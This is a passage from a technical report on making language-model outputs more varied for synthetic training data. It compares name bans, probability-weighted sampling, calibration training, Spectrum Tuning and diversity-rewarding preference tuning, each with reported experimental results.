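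| How the generator wrote the questions | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| One per call | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| List of five | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Five with probabilities | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 38.2% | 36.7% |

Because the same model wrote all the answers, the differences must come from the questions. Questions requested one at a time made the students worse in five of the six pairings of generator and student, while the more varied questions made them better. This is good evidence that a tuned model can write useful prompts if a team asks in the right way. None of the questions came from a base model, so the result doesn't show that a team can do without one.

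### Banning repeated names

A model that handles each request separately has no record of using the same name in hundreds of earlier stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared several remedies across 20 models. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories share a name, which averaged 7.3% with no remedy.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid lowered the chance of a match to about 1.6%. Other names partly replaced the banned ones, as matches on previously uncommon names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%, and Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. By Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own figures, most of the repetition disappeared, although they conclude that bans merely displace it.

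The ban also made the names less realistic. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in US records fell from 52% to 20%. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, had rarely named its characters but became more repetitive when given a list of forbidden names, using "Zorvath" 78 times. Jang and colleagues saw a similar shift with numbers. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they told it not to, it chose 37 in 52%.

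Keeping a running count works better than a fixed list. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' method, the model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. A program chooses set $i$ with probability

$$P(i)\;\propto\;\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's stated probability, $s_i$ measures how common the names have been in earlier stories, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, one set has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.2 and a score of zero. Their weights are 0.068 and 0.2, so the program picks the fresher set about three times as often.

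Even without a penalty, this process cut the chance of a match to 0.8%, but "Elara" remained the top name throughout one model's run of 209 stories. A strict version that avoids any name with a share of 2% or more cut the chance to 0.4%, and its names were nearly as realistic as before. It used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

This is mostly surface variety. The strict version repeats names less often than human fiction does, so it doesn't restore natural frequencies. The plots also depended on the prompts, and when the prompts no longer required each story to include pictograms, the stories became more alike, whatever the characters' names.

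A team could use the same counter for the type of conflict in each dilemma. A conflict is much harder to replace than a name, so the program would have to choose it before the model starts writing.

### Further training on the right frequencies

Further training can change the generator's probabilities directly. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 tuned models to draw random numbers. Each prompt named a distribution, such as a bell curve with a given average and spread, and asked for a single number. "Calibration" here means producing outputs at the requested rates, rather than judging how likely an answer is to be right.

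One version of the training uses random draws from the distribution as example answers, while the other gives the model the exact probability of each next token. Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.5. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6.

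Both versions typically cut the error by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution left out of training. The original models did not match that fit at any temperature that kept their answers valid.

The training also affected requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city. With the exact-probability version, the share of distinct answers in 100 calls rose from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B and from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B. The share fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. These requests have no agreed target, so a wider range of cities is not necessarily the right mix.

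On NoveltyBench, which gives higher scores for answers that are both different and good, 8 of the 12 models improved. GPT-OSS 20B's answers became more varied but less useful, so its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2. Scores on GSM8K mathematics problems also fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short, direct answers makes models less likely to reason. A team could limit this problem by using the retrained copy only to write dilemmas and the original model to answer them. Baldelli and colleagues didn't train student models on the output, so it isn't clear how much the dilemmas would improve.

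With enough human examples, ordinary SFT can raise or lower a tuned model's variety to bring it closer to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small tuned models on answers to three social surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median collision ratio was within 10% of the human level of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from the human level. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started close to 1 but rose to 2.22 early in training.

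The collision ratio measures only how concentrated the answers are, so if people split 70/30 and a model splits 30/70, the ratio is still a perfect 1. SFT on human answers should also correct the frequencies, since it trains the model to match how often people give each answer. But a team with 3,000 suitable dilemmas from real users may have less need for a broad generator.

Sorensen and colleagues developed Spectrum Tuning, which starts from a base model and replaces the usual instruction tuning. They collected more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable outputs, such as survey answers, poems and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order. The model makes one pass through the data, with the loss applied only to the outputs. To predict the first output, it has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. For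 later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones.

A generator needs this skill when a team puts a few real dilemmas in the prompt and wants more from the same source. Ordinary instruction tuning often weakens it. Across 76 comparisons on tasks of this kind, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. One task was to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from their earlier ones. The three versions of Gemma 3 12B were about equally accurate, at 40% to 43%, but the average loss was 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning, 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model must often have been very confident in a wrong answer.

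The Spectrum-tuned models also had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with the base and instruction-tuned versions. Sorensen and colleagues report that they often covered more of the valid outputs and came closer to target frequencies than either version. These results make Spectrum Tuning the most promising of these methods for writing varied prompts, though its developers tested the models' own outputs rather than student models trained on them. It also requires the base model's weights and produces a model that isn't trained for chat. If a team only needs better confidence scores for its labels, correcting the scores with the base model's probabilities takes fewer resources.

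### Changing preference tuning itself

Developers can also try to prevent the narrowing by rewarding unusual answers during preference tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe several variants of DPO that do this. One, DivPO, selects preference pairs by rarity as well as quality, so a good but unusual answer can be the preferred one in its pair.

The earlier formula for typicality bias shows why this could work, and how it could go too far. Raters' taste for typical text, with weight $\alpha$, raised the reference model's probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose the reward also includes a bonus for rarity, $-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The power is then

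$$1+\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\beta}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 0.05, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 lowers the power from 3 to 1, and equally good answers keep their original proportions. A $\gamma$ of 0.15 lowers it to zero, which makes them all equally likely. A larger bonus would favour the rarest answers. DivPO doesn't use this exact bonus, but any reward for rarity can overshoot in the same way, and the overshoot would appear as an improvement in a diversity score.

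Another variant, FTPO, trains a model to avoid particular overused words. Its developers report that it suppresses about 90% of them with less than 1% loss of quality. But when Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested an FTPO-trained model, new overused names appeared, as they had with the ban list.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) added a reward for novelty to RLHF in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A small network tries to predict the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has chosen. The worse the prediction, the larger the reward, but only if the token wasn't the model's most likely choice. As the network learns, familiar choices stop receiving this reward.

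Tests of the method covered four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In summarisation, it restored 8% to 51% of the variety in wording that ordinary RLHF had removed, measured by the share of distinct word sequences, but only 6% to 18% of the variety in meaning, measured by embeddings. Most of the improvement was therefore in wording. Quality didn't seem to suffer, since the reward model scored the summaries at least as highly as those from ordinary RLHF, but this is weak evidence because the same reward model had guided the training.

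Two papers from autumn 2026 instead train models to vary their answers on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses special tokens to request different kinds of answers. *PRISM* uses a similar control to give reinforcement learning a wider range of attempts to learn from. In mathematics and code, this preserved diversity during training and avoided the collapse seen when training began from an ordinary SFT model. Of the remedies that involve training, *PRISM* comes closest to being tested with a student. But the model was learning from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, which ethical dilemmas don't have.
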